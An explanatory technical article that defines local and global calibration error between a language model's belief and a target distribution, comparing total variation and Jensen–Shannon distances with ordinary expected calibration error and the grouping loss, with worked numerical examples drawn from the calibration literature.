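# Local and global calibration error between a language model's belief and a target distribution

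## What are a model's belief and a target distribution?

A language model gives a probability to every text it could produce in reply to an input, and so to every possible answer. In *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare these probabilities with a target distribution, the probabilities the answers should have, and call the distance between the two the calibration error. The local error is this distance at a single input, and the global error is its average over many inputs. They want to use the calibration error to choose which clarification question a model should ask its user. Researchers who simulate opinion surveys, or who train one model to grade another's replies, make much the same comparison under other names, such as distributional alignment.

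Suppose an assistant must predict which of two replies to a prompt people prefer. It gives reply A 70% and reply B 30%, but when many people choose, half pick A and half pick B. The query x is the whole input, which includes the prompt and both replies. The model's belief π(·|x) is the distribution it gives over the answers, here (0.7, 0.3), and the target distribution p(·|x) is the distribution of people's choices, here (0.5, 0.5). *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) formalises this by treating the preference at x as a biased coin, whose bias is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers B. It trains a model judge to report that bias, whereas a judge that returns only a verdict gives the same output for a 51/49 split as for a unanimous preference.

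The query distribution µ gives the probability of each query. These probabilities are the weights used to average errors across queries. For a deployed assistant, µ would follow its traffic, so a request that arrives a thousand times as often would count a thousand times as much. In experiments, µ is usually whatever list the researchers drew up. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) weights all questions equally, but a hundred of them come from a set of contentious American survey questions, and another hundred were chosen because countries disagree strongly on them. Averages over such a list describe disputed questions, and a µ taken from everyday use could give quite different averages.

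### Three kinds of target

The definition leaves open where the target comes from. Researchers have used at least three kinds of target: a single correct answer, one user's intention, and the distribution of preferences in a population. A 50/50 belief means something different for each kind.

For a factual question with one right answer, the target puts probability 1 on that answer and 0 on the rest. A 50/50 belief never matches such a target, but it can still be a useful signal of confidence. Over many queries with a 50/50 belief, the model's pick should be right about half the time. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes reading a model's probabilities as confidence in this way as the more common interpretation.

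A single user's intention also tends to be a single point, but the query alone does not specify it. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who types "Who is the present game minister of india?" and means the tenth minister of Youth Affairs and Sports. Someone else could type the same words and mean a different office, so the target depends on the user as well as the text. A 50/50 belief between two readings then means that the wording leaves both open, and the user can clarify which one they meant in one reply. In the experiments, a second language model replies in place of the user. Its prompt contains the true intent and the correct answer, so it acts as the oracle, the usual term for whatever supplies the target answer.

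When the target is the distribution of answers in a population, a 50/50 belief is a prediction that people split evenly between two answers. That prediction can be exactly right, and in the example of the two replies it is the only one that is. Baan and colleagues ask whether a uniform prediction means that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. A single distribution can't distinguish between these. They recommend using the distribution over answers to represent variation among people, and representing the model's uncertainty about its own prediction separately.

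Many training pipelines remove disagreement before it reaches the model, for instance by taking a majority vote. This is sensible when each question has one true answer and the disagreement is error, but when the target is the distribution of answers in a population, it discards what the model is supposed to predict. In ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, one premise is that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and the hypothesis is that she is sewing. Thirty-five annotators answered that the hypothesis follows from the premise, 34 that the premise contradicts it, and 31 chose neither. A majority vote would keep the first answer and discard the other 65 votes. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the dataset's strict guidelines make it hard to dismiss such splits as carelessness, and they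 use the whole vote distribution as the target.

When people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, the causes are often easy to name. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a hand analysis of examples from two preference datasets, found that people disagreed about length, formatting, matters of personal taste, and whether and how to refuse a request. Someone who prefers short replies isn't making a mistake by rejecting a long one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguous wording and differing values as causes. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a reward model (the scoring model used in much preference training) that has averaged over conflicting annotators cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. This claim is most convincing when the model is trained on majority labels instead of individual votes.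 A reward model fitted to every vote can still represent an even split by giving both replies the same score.

So a population target includes disagreement by definition, but the votes may not all express preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotation answers arise without any underlying preference, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous votes reveal little about whether voters have one. If half of a population always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, the votes split 50/50, just as they do if everybody is indifferent and picks at random. This difference is irrelevant for predicting votes, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to personalise the assistant, average the votes or ask people again.

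The target also depends on which population is chosen. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group prefer A, the pooled target is 50/50 and describes neither group. The votes in *Judging with Confidence* came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model that answered under randomly drawn personas, so the target describes a simulated population.

### Reading a belief from a model

A model's "belief" here is a probability distribution over outputs, and the term doesn't imply that the model has convictions or inner states. Researchers obtain this distribution from token probabilities, repeated sampling, or a confidence percentage that the model outputs, and these methods can give widely different results for the same model.

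Before it outputs a token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", a researcher can take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) measures models' beliefs this way. For most of the models it tests, the probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, while human raters split about evenly on many of the same statements.

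In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. For a one-token answer at the model's unmodified settings, the counts converge on the token probabilities, but they no longer do so if the model writes out some reasoning first. Free-text answers must also be grouped by meaning, since different strings can mean the same thing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Li and colleagues therefore draw five free-text answers, have a model group them by meaning, and take the share of each group as the belief. Five draws can only give multiples of 20%, so this method cannot produce a belief of 70/30, and such a small sample also introduces sampling error.

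The third option is to ask the model to state the distribution, for example as "A: 70%, B: 30%". Meister and colleagues compared this with token probabilities and with a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 draws in a single response. In their first test, the prompt gave a coin's bias and asked the model to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the given bias. The stated percentages and the written sequences of draws were much closer to it.

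The same pattern held when models were compared with the opinions of demographic groups. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, GPT-4's average distance from the groups was 0.550 when measured by its token probabilities, 0.278 by its written sequences and 0.229 by its stated percentages. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, so GPT-4 was worse than this baseline by the first method and clearly better by the other two, though only the way of reading its belief had changed.

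The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, but later work partly supports the result. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated distributions because of it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated distributions with repeatedly sampled ones on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models were closer to people when they stated the distribution. Models built for behavioural science tended to be closer when they were sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on its sampled distributions and last on its stated ones.

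*Judging with Confidence* also shows that a model's measured error depends on how its belief is read. Before any extra training, Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.126 when it stated a percentage immediately, 0.116 when its belief was read from token probabilities, and 0.107 when it reasoned before stating a percentage. No reading is best in every case, and a reported distance is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. If the assistant with the two replies wrote "70%" while its token probabilities were 98/2, it would have two beliefs in this sense. The token probabilities would determine which reply it picks when it has to choose, but a reader would see the written figure.

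### Three measures of distance

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, with the sum running over all answers y:

TV(π, p) = ½ Σ |π(y|x) − p(y|x)|

For the two replies, TV is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric in the two distributions. Baan and colleagues interpret it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Here, the belief and the target therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points on any set of answers. The distances that Meister and colleagues report are averages of TV.

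The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ ( p(y|x) / π(y|x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model's belief is the average number of extra bits needed to record each of people's choices with a code designed for the belief instead of the target. If the target gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and the model's belief gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126 bits. Swapping the belief and the target gives about 0.119 bits, so the order matters.

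A worse problem is that the divergence is infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that people do choose, because the fraction's denominator is then zero. A single such query makes the average over all queries infinite too. Zeros are common in practice. For example, an answer with a true probability of 30% is missing from five independent samples about 17% of the time. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the divergence finite, but its size then depends on the number chosen. If half of the people choose B and the model gives it zero probability, the divergence is about 4 bits with a replacement value of one in a thousand and about 9 bits with one in a million.

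The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½ (π + p):

JS(π, p) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m)

The average, m, gives some probability to every answer that either distribution allows, so both divergences from it are finite. JS ranges from 0 to 1 bit. For the two replies, m is (0.6, 0.4), the divergences are 0.031 and 0.029 bits, and JS is about 0.030 bits. If the belief is 100/0 and the target is the same even split, JS is 0.311 bits and TV is 0.50, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the belief is infinite.

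Li and colleagues allow either TV or JS as the distance in their calibration error, but an error of 0.03 may be tiny under TV and considerable under JS. For small gaps, JS shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. If the target is 50/50, moving the belief from 70/30 to 60/40 halves TV to 0.10 and cuts JS to about a quarter, 0.007. They prove a one-way bound, that TV is at most √(2 · JS), so a small JS rules out a large TV.

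### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, as Lin and colleagues describe. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or computation can in principle reduce. This distinction matters in practice because an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while a missing fact calls for a search.

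The mathematical version assumes many models that all fit the training data. Entropy, −Σ q log₂ q for a distribution q, measures spread. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for 50/50. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction is exactly the sum of an aleatoric part, the average entropy of the single models, and an epistemic part, which measures how far the models disagree. If every model gives 50/50, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half of the models put all their probability on A and the other half on B, the averaged prediction is again 50/50 and the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A deployed language model is a single model, so the formula counts all its uncertainty as aleatoric, including any that comes from ignorance.

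Li and colleagues start from the usual meanings of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but use the terms for two other quantities that they can measure. Their aleatoric uncertainty, Ale, is the probability that the belief assigns to wrong answers, which are those with zero probability under the target. Their epistemic uncertainty, Epi, is the entropy of the belief.

Ale and Epi differ greatly from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the standard sense. In the running example, Epi is 0.88 bits and Ale is 0, because people choose both replies and so neither is wrong. Yet an evenly divided population is the textbook case of high aleatoric uncertainty. A model that is certain of a falsehood has an Ale of 1 and an Epi of 0, although its missing knowledge would normally be called epistemic uncertainty. "Error rate" is a safer name for Ale, and "spread" is a safer name for Epi.

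The published formula for Ale in free-text answers also scales the grades incorrectly. A grading model scores each group of answers from 0 to 4, and the formula divides the score by 10, the sum of the possible scores. A perfect answer therefore counts as only 0.4 correct, and Ale can never fall below 0.6. The paper reports values as low as 0.127 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, so these were presumably calculated with a different scaling.

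## How are local and global calibration error defined?

Li and colleagues write the local calibration error at a query x as

Cal_x(π, p) = d( π(·|x), p(·|x) )

where d is a distance between two distributions, either TV or JS. The global calibration error is the expected local error when queries come from the query distribution µ:

Cal(π, p) = E_{x∼µ} [ Cal_x(π, p) ]

For a finite list of queries, the global error is the sum of the local errors, each multiplied by the probability of its query. In the example of the two replies, the local error is 0.20 under TV. If the only other query is an equally common comparison on which the assistant's belief matches people's choices exactly, the global error is 0.10.

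Li and colleagues introduce the word "local" in an appendix, describing this error as "measuring the misalignment between the model's belief and the target distribution". They call the average simply the calibration error. Baan and colleagues had defined almost the same pair of quantities in 2022 under the name DistCE. They compute the TV between a classifier's prediction and the human vote shares for one text, then average it over a dataset.

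In their proofs, Li and colleagues also use the symbol Cal for the difference between the total probabilities that the belief and the target give to one set of question–answer pairs. This difference is never larger than the global error in TV, but it can be much smaller. In the running example, if the set contains both replies, each distribution gives it probability 1, so the difference is 0 even though the TV is 0.20.

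### The error during a conversation

When a model asks its user questions, its belief changes from turn to turn. Li and colleagues therefore index the local error by the turn t:

D_t(x) = Cal_x(π_θt, p)

The model's parameters, which θ usually denotes, stay fixed during the conversation. Each turn adds the model's question and the user's reply to the prompt, and the belief at turn t is the distribution over answers given x and the conversation so far. In the paper's example about the Indian "game minister", the error at the user's question is 0.988 before any clarification, 0.746 after one reply and 0.269 at the end.

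The target p has no turn index in this formula, which suits a single user's intention that stays the same while the user explains it, but not a population target. Suppose people split evenly between preferring a long and a short reply, but 80% of those who ask for brevity prefer the short one. A model that reads such a request and moves its belief from 50/50 to 80/20 has updated correctly, yet its TV from the old target rises from 0 to 0.30. The target must be conditioned on the same conversation as the belief, and Li and colleagues elsewhere describe comparing the two under the same dialogue history.

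Cal_x also applies to clarification questions. The belief is the model's prediction of how the user will reply, and the target is the distribution of the user's actual reply. So a model can have a large error at the user's original question and a small one at a clarification question, for instance if it can't identify which minister the user means but correctly predicts that the user is asking about India.

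### Comparisons of two responses

Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It gives each response to a prompt a numerical reward and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

q = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here q is the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B. If the true probability is p, the belief is (q, 1 − q) and the target is (p, 1 − p). Both answers are off by the same amount, so

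TV = ½ ( |q − p| + |(1 − q) − (1 − p)| ) = |q − p|

The local error in TV is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability of preferring the first response. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the signed difference q − p the judge discrepancy (an LLM judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person). The sign, which the local error discards, shows which response the judge favours too much.

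The same error in a reward difference can produce different errors in probability. If two responses should have equal rewards and the model puts A ahead by 1, it predicts 73% instead of 50%, a local error of 0.23. If A should be ahead by 4 and the model puts it ahead by 5, it predicts 99.3% instead of 98.2%, a local error of 0.011, about twenty times smaller. Du and colleagues therefore distinguish discrepancies in probability from discrepancies in log-odds, the scale on which reward differences add up. Local error in TV is measured in probability, so it is insensitive to mistakes about comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees.

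A Bradley–Terry model also cannot always reach zero error, even with unlimited data. Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The model must therefore predict a probability of 50% or lower for at least one of these three preferences, so at least one local error is 1/6 or more. Giving all three responses the same reward makes the local error exactly 1/6 on each pair.

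### Why the average depends on the queries

Two models can have the same global error and fail in very different ways. Suppose model M has a local error of 0.4 at each of two queries, while model N has no error at one and an error of 0.8 at the other. Their global errors depend on how often each query occurs:

| Probabilities of the two queries | Model M (errors 0.4 and 0.4) | Model N (errors 0 and 0.8) |
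|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The models tie when the queries are weighted equally, but either one can look clearly better under the other weights. Global error therefore depends on both the model and the query distribution, so a published figure only applies to a deployment whose users ask similar things.

The weights also shift when an algorithm chooses which queries to label. If it selects queries with large errors, the average over those queries will overstate the error on ordinary traffic. A related problem affects ordinary calibration, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Du and colleagues write that a judge calibrated on a reference set of comparisons may not be calibrated on the comparisons an algorithm selects.

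The average can also hide changes within one model. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a text classifier, on the ChaosNLI votes. This method divides the classifier's internal scores by a constant, here 2, before converting them to probabilities, which makes confident predictions less confident. The mean local error fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22, but the individual errors changed more. Fewer were very large, but fewer were also near zero, so the scaling had worsened some predictions that had matched the votes well.

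A small global error limits the local errors on common queries but not on rare ones. Since no local error is negative, a query with probability w can have an error of at most Cal/w. If the global error is 0.10, queries with an error of 0.5 or more can make up at most 20% of the traffic. But for a query that makes up 1% of the traffic, the limit is 10, which has no effect because TV can't exceed 1.

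### Worst cases and subgroups

One remedy is to report the largest local error, which depends on which queries are in the list but not on their weights. If it is below 0.1, the global error is below 0.1 for every µ on that list. However, a single odd query can determine the maximum.

Averages over subgroups of queries fall between local and global error in scope. A developer could report the global error separately for medical questions, coding requests and creative writing, or report only the worst of the three. Splitting the people instead of the queries changes the target. For the two groups in the earlier example, where 90% and 10% preferred reply A, a 50/50 belief has no error against the pooled target but an error of 0.40 against each group, which no breakdown by type of query would reveal.

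Similar summaries exist in research on classifiers, where "local" has another meaning. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) uses "local calibration error" for the gap between a classifier's average confidence and its accuracy over a neighbourhood of similar inputs with similar confidence. The measure needs a neighbourhood because most datasets contain each input only once, with a single label, which is too little to estimate a distribution. A hundred votes on the same query are enough to estimate the distribution for that query alone.

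Luo and colleagues found that errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over broad groups. For ImageNet photographs in one confidence range, a classifier's average confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.0061, but the average local error was 0.0411 because the classifier was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. Errors can't cancel in Li and colleagues' global error because it averages the distances computed at each query, and distances are never negative.

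As Luo and colleagues shrank the neighbourhoods towards single photographs, the largest local error went to 1, its highest possible value. Each photograph has only one label, so a single confident mistake can push the maximum that high. This made the maximum hard to use at the finest scale, so they settled on neighbourhoods of intermediate size.

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) extend the neighbourhood definition from the classifier's top answer to its whole distribution in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*. They call a classifier locally calibrated only if its prediction is close to the label frequencies around every input, a worst-case requirement. For one image classifier, their training method cut the largest local error by about 64% and the average by 36%, so the two measures can improve by different amounts. They contrast their approach with multicalibration,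 which requires ordinary calibration within every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can identify. Multicalibration works best when the data have meaningful columns such as age. A neural network's internal features have no such labels, and Barbera and colleagues consider searching them for subgroups computationally intractable.

### How TV and JS compare

The bound TV² ≤ 2 · JS follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates TV to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

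TV(P, Q)² ≤ ½ KL(P ‖ Q)

This holds when the divergence is in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms (1 bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats). The average m in the definition of JS is halfway between π and p, so its TV from each is half of TV(π, p). Pinsker's inequality then gives

KL(π ‖ m) ≥ 2 · ( ½ TV(π, p) )² = ½ TV(π, p)²

and the same for KL(p ‖ m). JS is the mean of these two divergences, so it is at least ½ TV², which rearranges to TV² ≤ 2 · JS.

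With JS in bits, the bound becomes TV² ≤ 2 ln 2 · JS, or about 1.39 · JS. For the two replies, JS is 0.030 bits, so TV can be at most 0.205. The actual value is 0.20, so the bound is nearly exact here. The same relation holds for the global errors, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares:

Cal_TV ≤ √(2 · Cal_JS)

Li and colleagues give this last inequality, but their proof needs JS in nats, while their experiments use a JS that runs from 0 to 1, which means bits. The bound still holds with JS in bits, but it is looser. Their appendix also writes TV without the factor ½. The bound fails if a reader takes that literally, because the absolute differences for the two replies sum to 0.4, about twice the permitted 0.205.

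*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) gives a limit in the other direction. In the units used here, JS in bits is never larger than TV. A small value of either measure therefore guarantees a fairly small value of the other, but doesn't determine it exactly. The paper also gives the exact range of JS for a given TV. At a TV of 0.50, JS can be anywhere from 0.189 to 0.311 bits when there are two possible answers, and up to 0.5 bits when there are three or more.

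TV and JS can therefore rank queries differently. Suppose that on one comparison the model gives reply A a probability of 75%, while only 25% of people choose it. On a second comparison, the model gives A 100%, while 60% of people choose it. TV is larger on the first comparison (0.50 against 0.40), but JS is larger on the second (0.236 bits against 0.189). A rule that selects the comparison with the largest local error would pick the first under TV and the second under JS. JS is relatively high when the model gives no probability to an answer that many people choose, and in this case that outweighs the 75/25 belief being wrong about which reply the majority chooses.

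The choice of distance also affects how models compare. Models M and N tied at 0.40 under TV with equal weights. Suppose that in every error the belief and target mirror each other, such as 70/30 against 30/70 for an error of 0.4 and 90/10 against 10/90 for an error of 0.8. The global error in JS is then 0.119 bits for M and 0.266 bits for N. JS more than doubles when such a gap doubles, so one error of 0.8 adds more to the global error than two errors of 0.4. Whether that is desirable depends on the application. An average in TV is easier to interpret because it can be read as percentage points of misplaced probability.

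TV has another practical advantage when the available target is only a stand-in for the real one, as with votes from simulated personas. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the model's error against real people is at most its error against the simulated ones plus the distance between the simulated and real votes. JS doesn't obey this inequality. For example, 100/0 and 0/100 are each 0.311 bits from 50/50, but they are 1 bit from each other, which is more than the sum. The square root of JS does obey the inequality, as Briët and Harremoës note, and researchers often report it as the "Jensen–Shannon distance". For the two replies it is 0.17, which a reader could easily mistake for the JS itself, which is much smaller.

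### Uses of the two errors

The global error is useful for judging a whole model, such as when choosing which of two models to deploy for a given kind of traffic or checking whether further training has helped. Li and colleagues use it to track models through a conversation, averaging the error over 100 queries after each turn. The queries, weights, distance and method of reading the belief must stay the same across such comparisons.

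Developers can use the local error to find faults. They can sort the queries by it and read the worst ones, which may mostly concern refusals, for example, or long replies. Li and colleagues call it a "diagnostic metric" and also an "optimization target", because they use it to choose which question to ask next. They distinguish asking clarification questions from active learning, which collects labels to improve a model on all its inputs. A clarification question is meant to help with one user's request, so the error at that request is what matters to the user, even if the model's global error is low.

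## How do they differ from ordinary calibration error?

A weather forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Li and colleagues introduce their calibration error with this example, but the distance they define is a stricter test. Ordinary calibration is measured by averaging over all the cases with the same forecast, whereas the distance compares belief and target at each query separately, so an error at one query cannot offset an error at another.

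Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, write the condition for ordinary calibration as

P( Y = y | forecast = F ) = F(y) for every answer y and every forecast F

where Y is the answer that actually occurs. The probability on the left depends on the forecast and not on the query that led to it. Baan and colleagues give an example with three classes. Among all the texts for which a classifier predicts (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the first class should be correct for 90%, the second for 7% and the third for 3%.

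For a choice between replies A and B, let q(x) be the model's probability for A at query x, and p(x) the target probability. Let c(q) be the average of p(x) over all queries at which the model gives A the probability q. The ordinary calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and this pooled share:

ECE = E_{x∼µ} | c(q(x)) − q(x) |

Ordinary calibration error is usually called expected calibration error (ECE). Most studies compute it only for the model's top answer, by comparing the model's confidence in that answer with how often it is correct. They group similar confidences into bins because few cases have exactly the same confidence.

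In one sentence, Li and colleagues treat the frequency of correct answers among responses with similar confidence as equal to p(y|x), the target probability at a single query. That frequency is pooled over many queries, so it equals p(y|x) at each of them only if they all have the same target probability.

### A calibrated model with an error at every query

Suppose two queries are equally common, and 90% of people prefer reply A on one but only 10% do on the other. A model that gives A a 50% probability on both is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because people choose A in half of the cases with that forecast. But its local error in total variation (TV) is 0.4 on each query, so its global error is also 0.4.

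Moving the forecasts towards the targets can even make the ordinary error worse:

| Model's probability for A at the two queries | Ordinary calibration error | Global error in TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the middle row is closer to people's choices at both queries than the model in the row above. But it gives the two queries different forecasts, so they are no longer pooled together and their errors don't cancel.

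Kuleshov and Deshpande point out that a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of the positive class is calibrated. The 50/50 model is such a classifier. They therefore want forecasts to be sharp, meaning as concentrated as possible, as well as calibrated. The forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 are also calibrated, and they are sharper than 50/50.

### Why the ordinary error is never the larger one

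For binary answers, the ordinary calibration error can't exceed the global error in TV. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. For all the queries with the same forecast q,

| c(q) − q | = | E[ p(x) − q(x) | q(x) = q ] | ≤ E[ |p(x) − q(x)| | q(x) = q ]

Averaging both sides over the forecasts gives

ECE ≤ E_{x∼µ} |p(x) − q(x)| = Cal(π, p)

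because |p(x) − q(x)| is the local error in TV. The two sides are equal when, within each pool of queries with the same forecast, all the errors have the same sign. If a model overstates the appeal of reply A everywhere, nothing cancels and the ordinary error equals the global one. A large ordinary error therefore proves that the global error is large, but a small one proves nothing about it. The argument also covers the top-answer version with any number of answers, because the error in the probability of a single answer is never larger than the TV.

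The proof assumes that the observed answers are random draws from the target, and majority-vote labels break this assumption. Baan and colleagues tested an "oracle" classifier that predicts the 100 annotators' exact vote shares. Its local error is 0 for every text, but its ECE against the majority label was 0.25. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, while its average confidence must have been about 75%. RoBERTa's ECE was 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the oracle. If Baan and colleagues had scored each text against one randomly drawn vote, the oracle's ordinary calibration error would have been 0 apart from sampling noise.

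### What "local" can refer to

Some authors would call the gap |c(q) − q| at one forecast local, since it concerns only the cases with, say, 70% confidence. Luo and colleagues narrow the pool further by requiring the inputs to be similar as well. Their local calibration error at x is

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, x_i) · (confidence_i − correct_i) | / Σ k(x, x_i)

The sums run over all inputs in the same confidence range as x, and correct_i is 1 or 0. The weight k(x, x_i) is larger for inputs whose internal neural network features resemble those of x. An adjustable width controls how quickly the weight falls as the features become less similar. If the width is very small, only x counts, and if it is very large, all inputs in the range count equally and LCE becomes the ordinary error for that range.

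The cancelling errors they found among ImageNet photographs in 2021 were in the confidence range with the best ordinary calibration. In the worst-calibrated range, the ordinary gap was 0.0746 and the average LCE was 0.0629, so there was little cancellation. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) still treats LCE as a fair way to compare different kinds of recalibration methods. Barbera and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on LCE for classifiers that are locally calibrated by their own definition.

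Researchers can also define the pool by subject. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a language model that answers questions about the capitals of American states and about citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be overconfident about the citations and underconfident about the capitals, yet perfectly calibrated over both together. Measuring calibration within each group would reveal this, but only if the chosen groups separated the two subjects.

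Baan and colleagues condition calibration on the input instead of the forecast, which reduces the pool to a single text. P(Y = y | X = x) must then equal the model's probability for y at x. Li and colleagues' local error measures the violation of this condition. The choice of pool matters in practice. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but only slightly reduced its average distance from the votes.

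### The grouping loss

The 50/50 model fails because the target varies among queries with the same forecast. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate the size of this variation, known as the grouping loss. In their example, a classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but it could be that everybody in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

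The grouping loss is one part of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. For binary answers, with c standing for the pooled share c(q),

E[(q − Y)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss remains even if the model predicts every target exactly. For the 50/50 model, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.09, which add up to a Brier score of 0.25. (Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum over both answers, which doubles every term.)

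The calibration loss and the grouping loss add up to E[(q − p)²], the mean square of the local errors in TV. So when errors are squared, the grouping loss is exactly the part of the local errors that ordinary calibration error leaves out.

A calibrated model with high accuracy can still have the wrong belief at individual queries. Suppose a model assigns reply A a probability of 70% at each of two equally common queries, and the target probabilities are 60% and 80%. The model is calibrated because the targets average 70%, and it picks the more popular reply both times, but its belief is off by 10 percentage points at each query.

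The target p(x) is unknown when each input has a single label, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar confidence and train a decision tree on the network's internal features to split these inputs into regions with different outcome frequencies. They then measure the frequencies in each region on separate data and correct for sampling noise. If the frequencies still differ, the classifier has a grouping loss. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses variation within each region.

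They applied this to 15 image classifiers of the time, all trained on ImageNet photographs. Most had a substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs. They also fine-tuned BART, a language model from 2019, to recognise five topics of questions on Yahoo Answers. They found no grouping loss on those topics, but found some on five unseen ones. Recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. Methods such as temperature scaling change the confidence by a fixed rule, so two inputs that start with the same confidence also end with the same confidence.

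*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a substantial grouping loss in the confidence scores of larger language models as well. This loss appeared both in groups the researchers defined and in groups a decision tree found. The models were also overconfident on average. In one example, answers with about 50% confidence were correct about 20% of the time.

### Mapping where the errors cancel

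Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to locate the regions of over- and underconfidence that a pooled average hides. They define a miscalibration field, which gives each input x the value

δ(x) = E[ Y − f(X) | X = x ]

where f(x) is the model's probability that Y is 1. For a choice between two replies, with Y = 1 if the annotator prefers A, this is p(x) − q(x). The size of δ(x) is then the local calibration error in TV, and the sign shows its direction: the model gives A too much probability if δ(x) is negative and too little if it is positive.

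Their data contain only one label per input. The single difference r = y − f(x) is therefore very noisy: for a forecast of 0.7 it is always either 0.3 or −0.7, whatever the target is. To reduce the noise, they average the differences over similar inputs:

δ̂(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) · r_i / Σ K(x, x_i)

The weight K(x, x_i) is exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood and φ is a small neural network that converts the language model's internal representation of a prompt into a vector of 128 numbers. Two inputs are treated as more similar, and the weight is larger, when their vectors are closer together.

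φ is trained to maximise the average of δ̂². If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, their differences cancel and δ̂ is close to 0, so the objective favours representations that separate them. On its own, the objective would also favour isolating every training example, which would fit the noise in its label. A penalty on neighbourhoods with a total weight below 20 prevents this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the σ and penalty strength that give the best Brier score when δ̂ is added to the model's probabilities on separate data.

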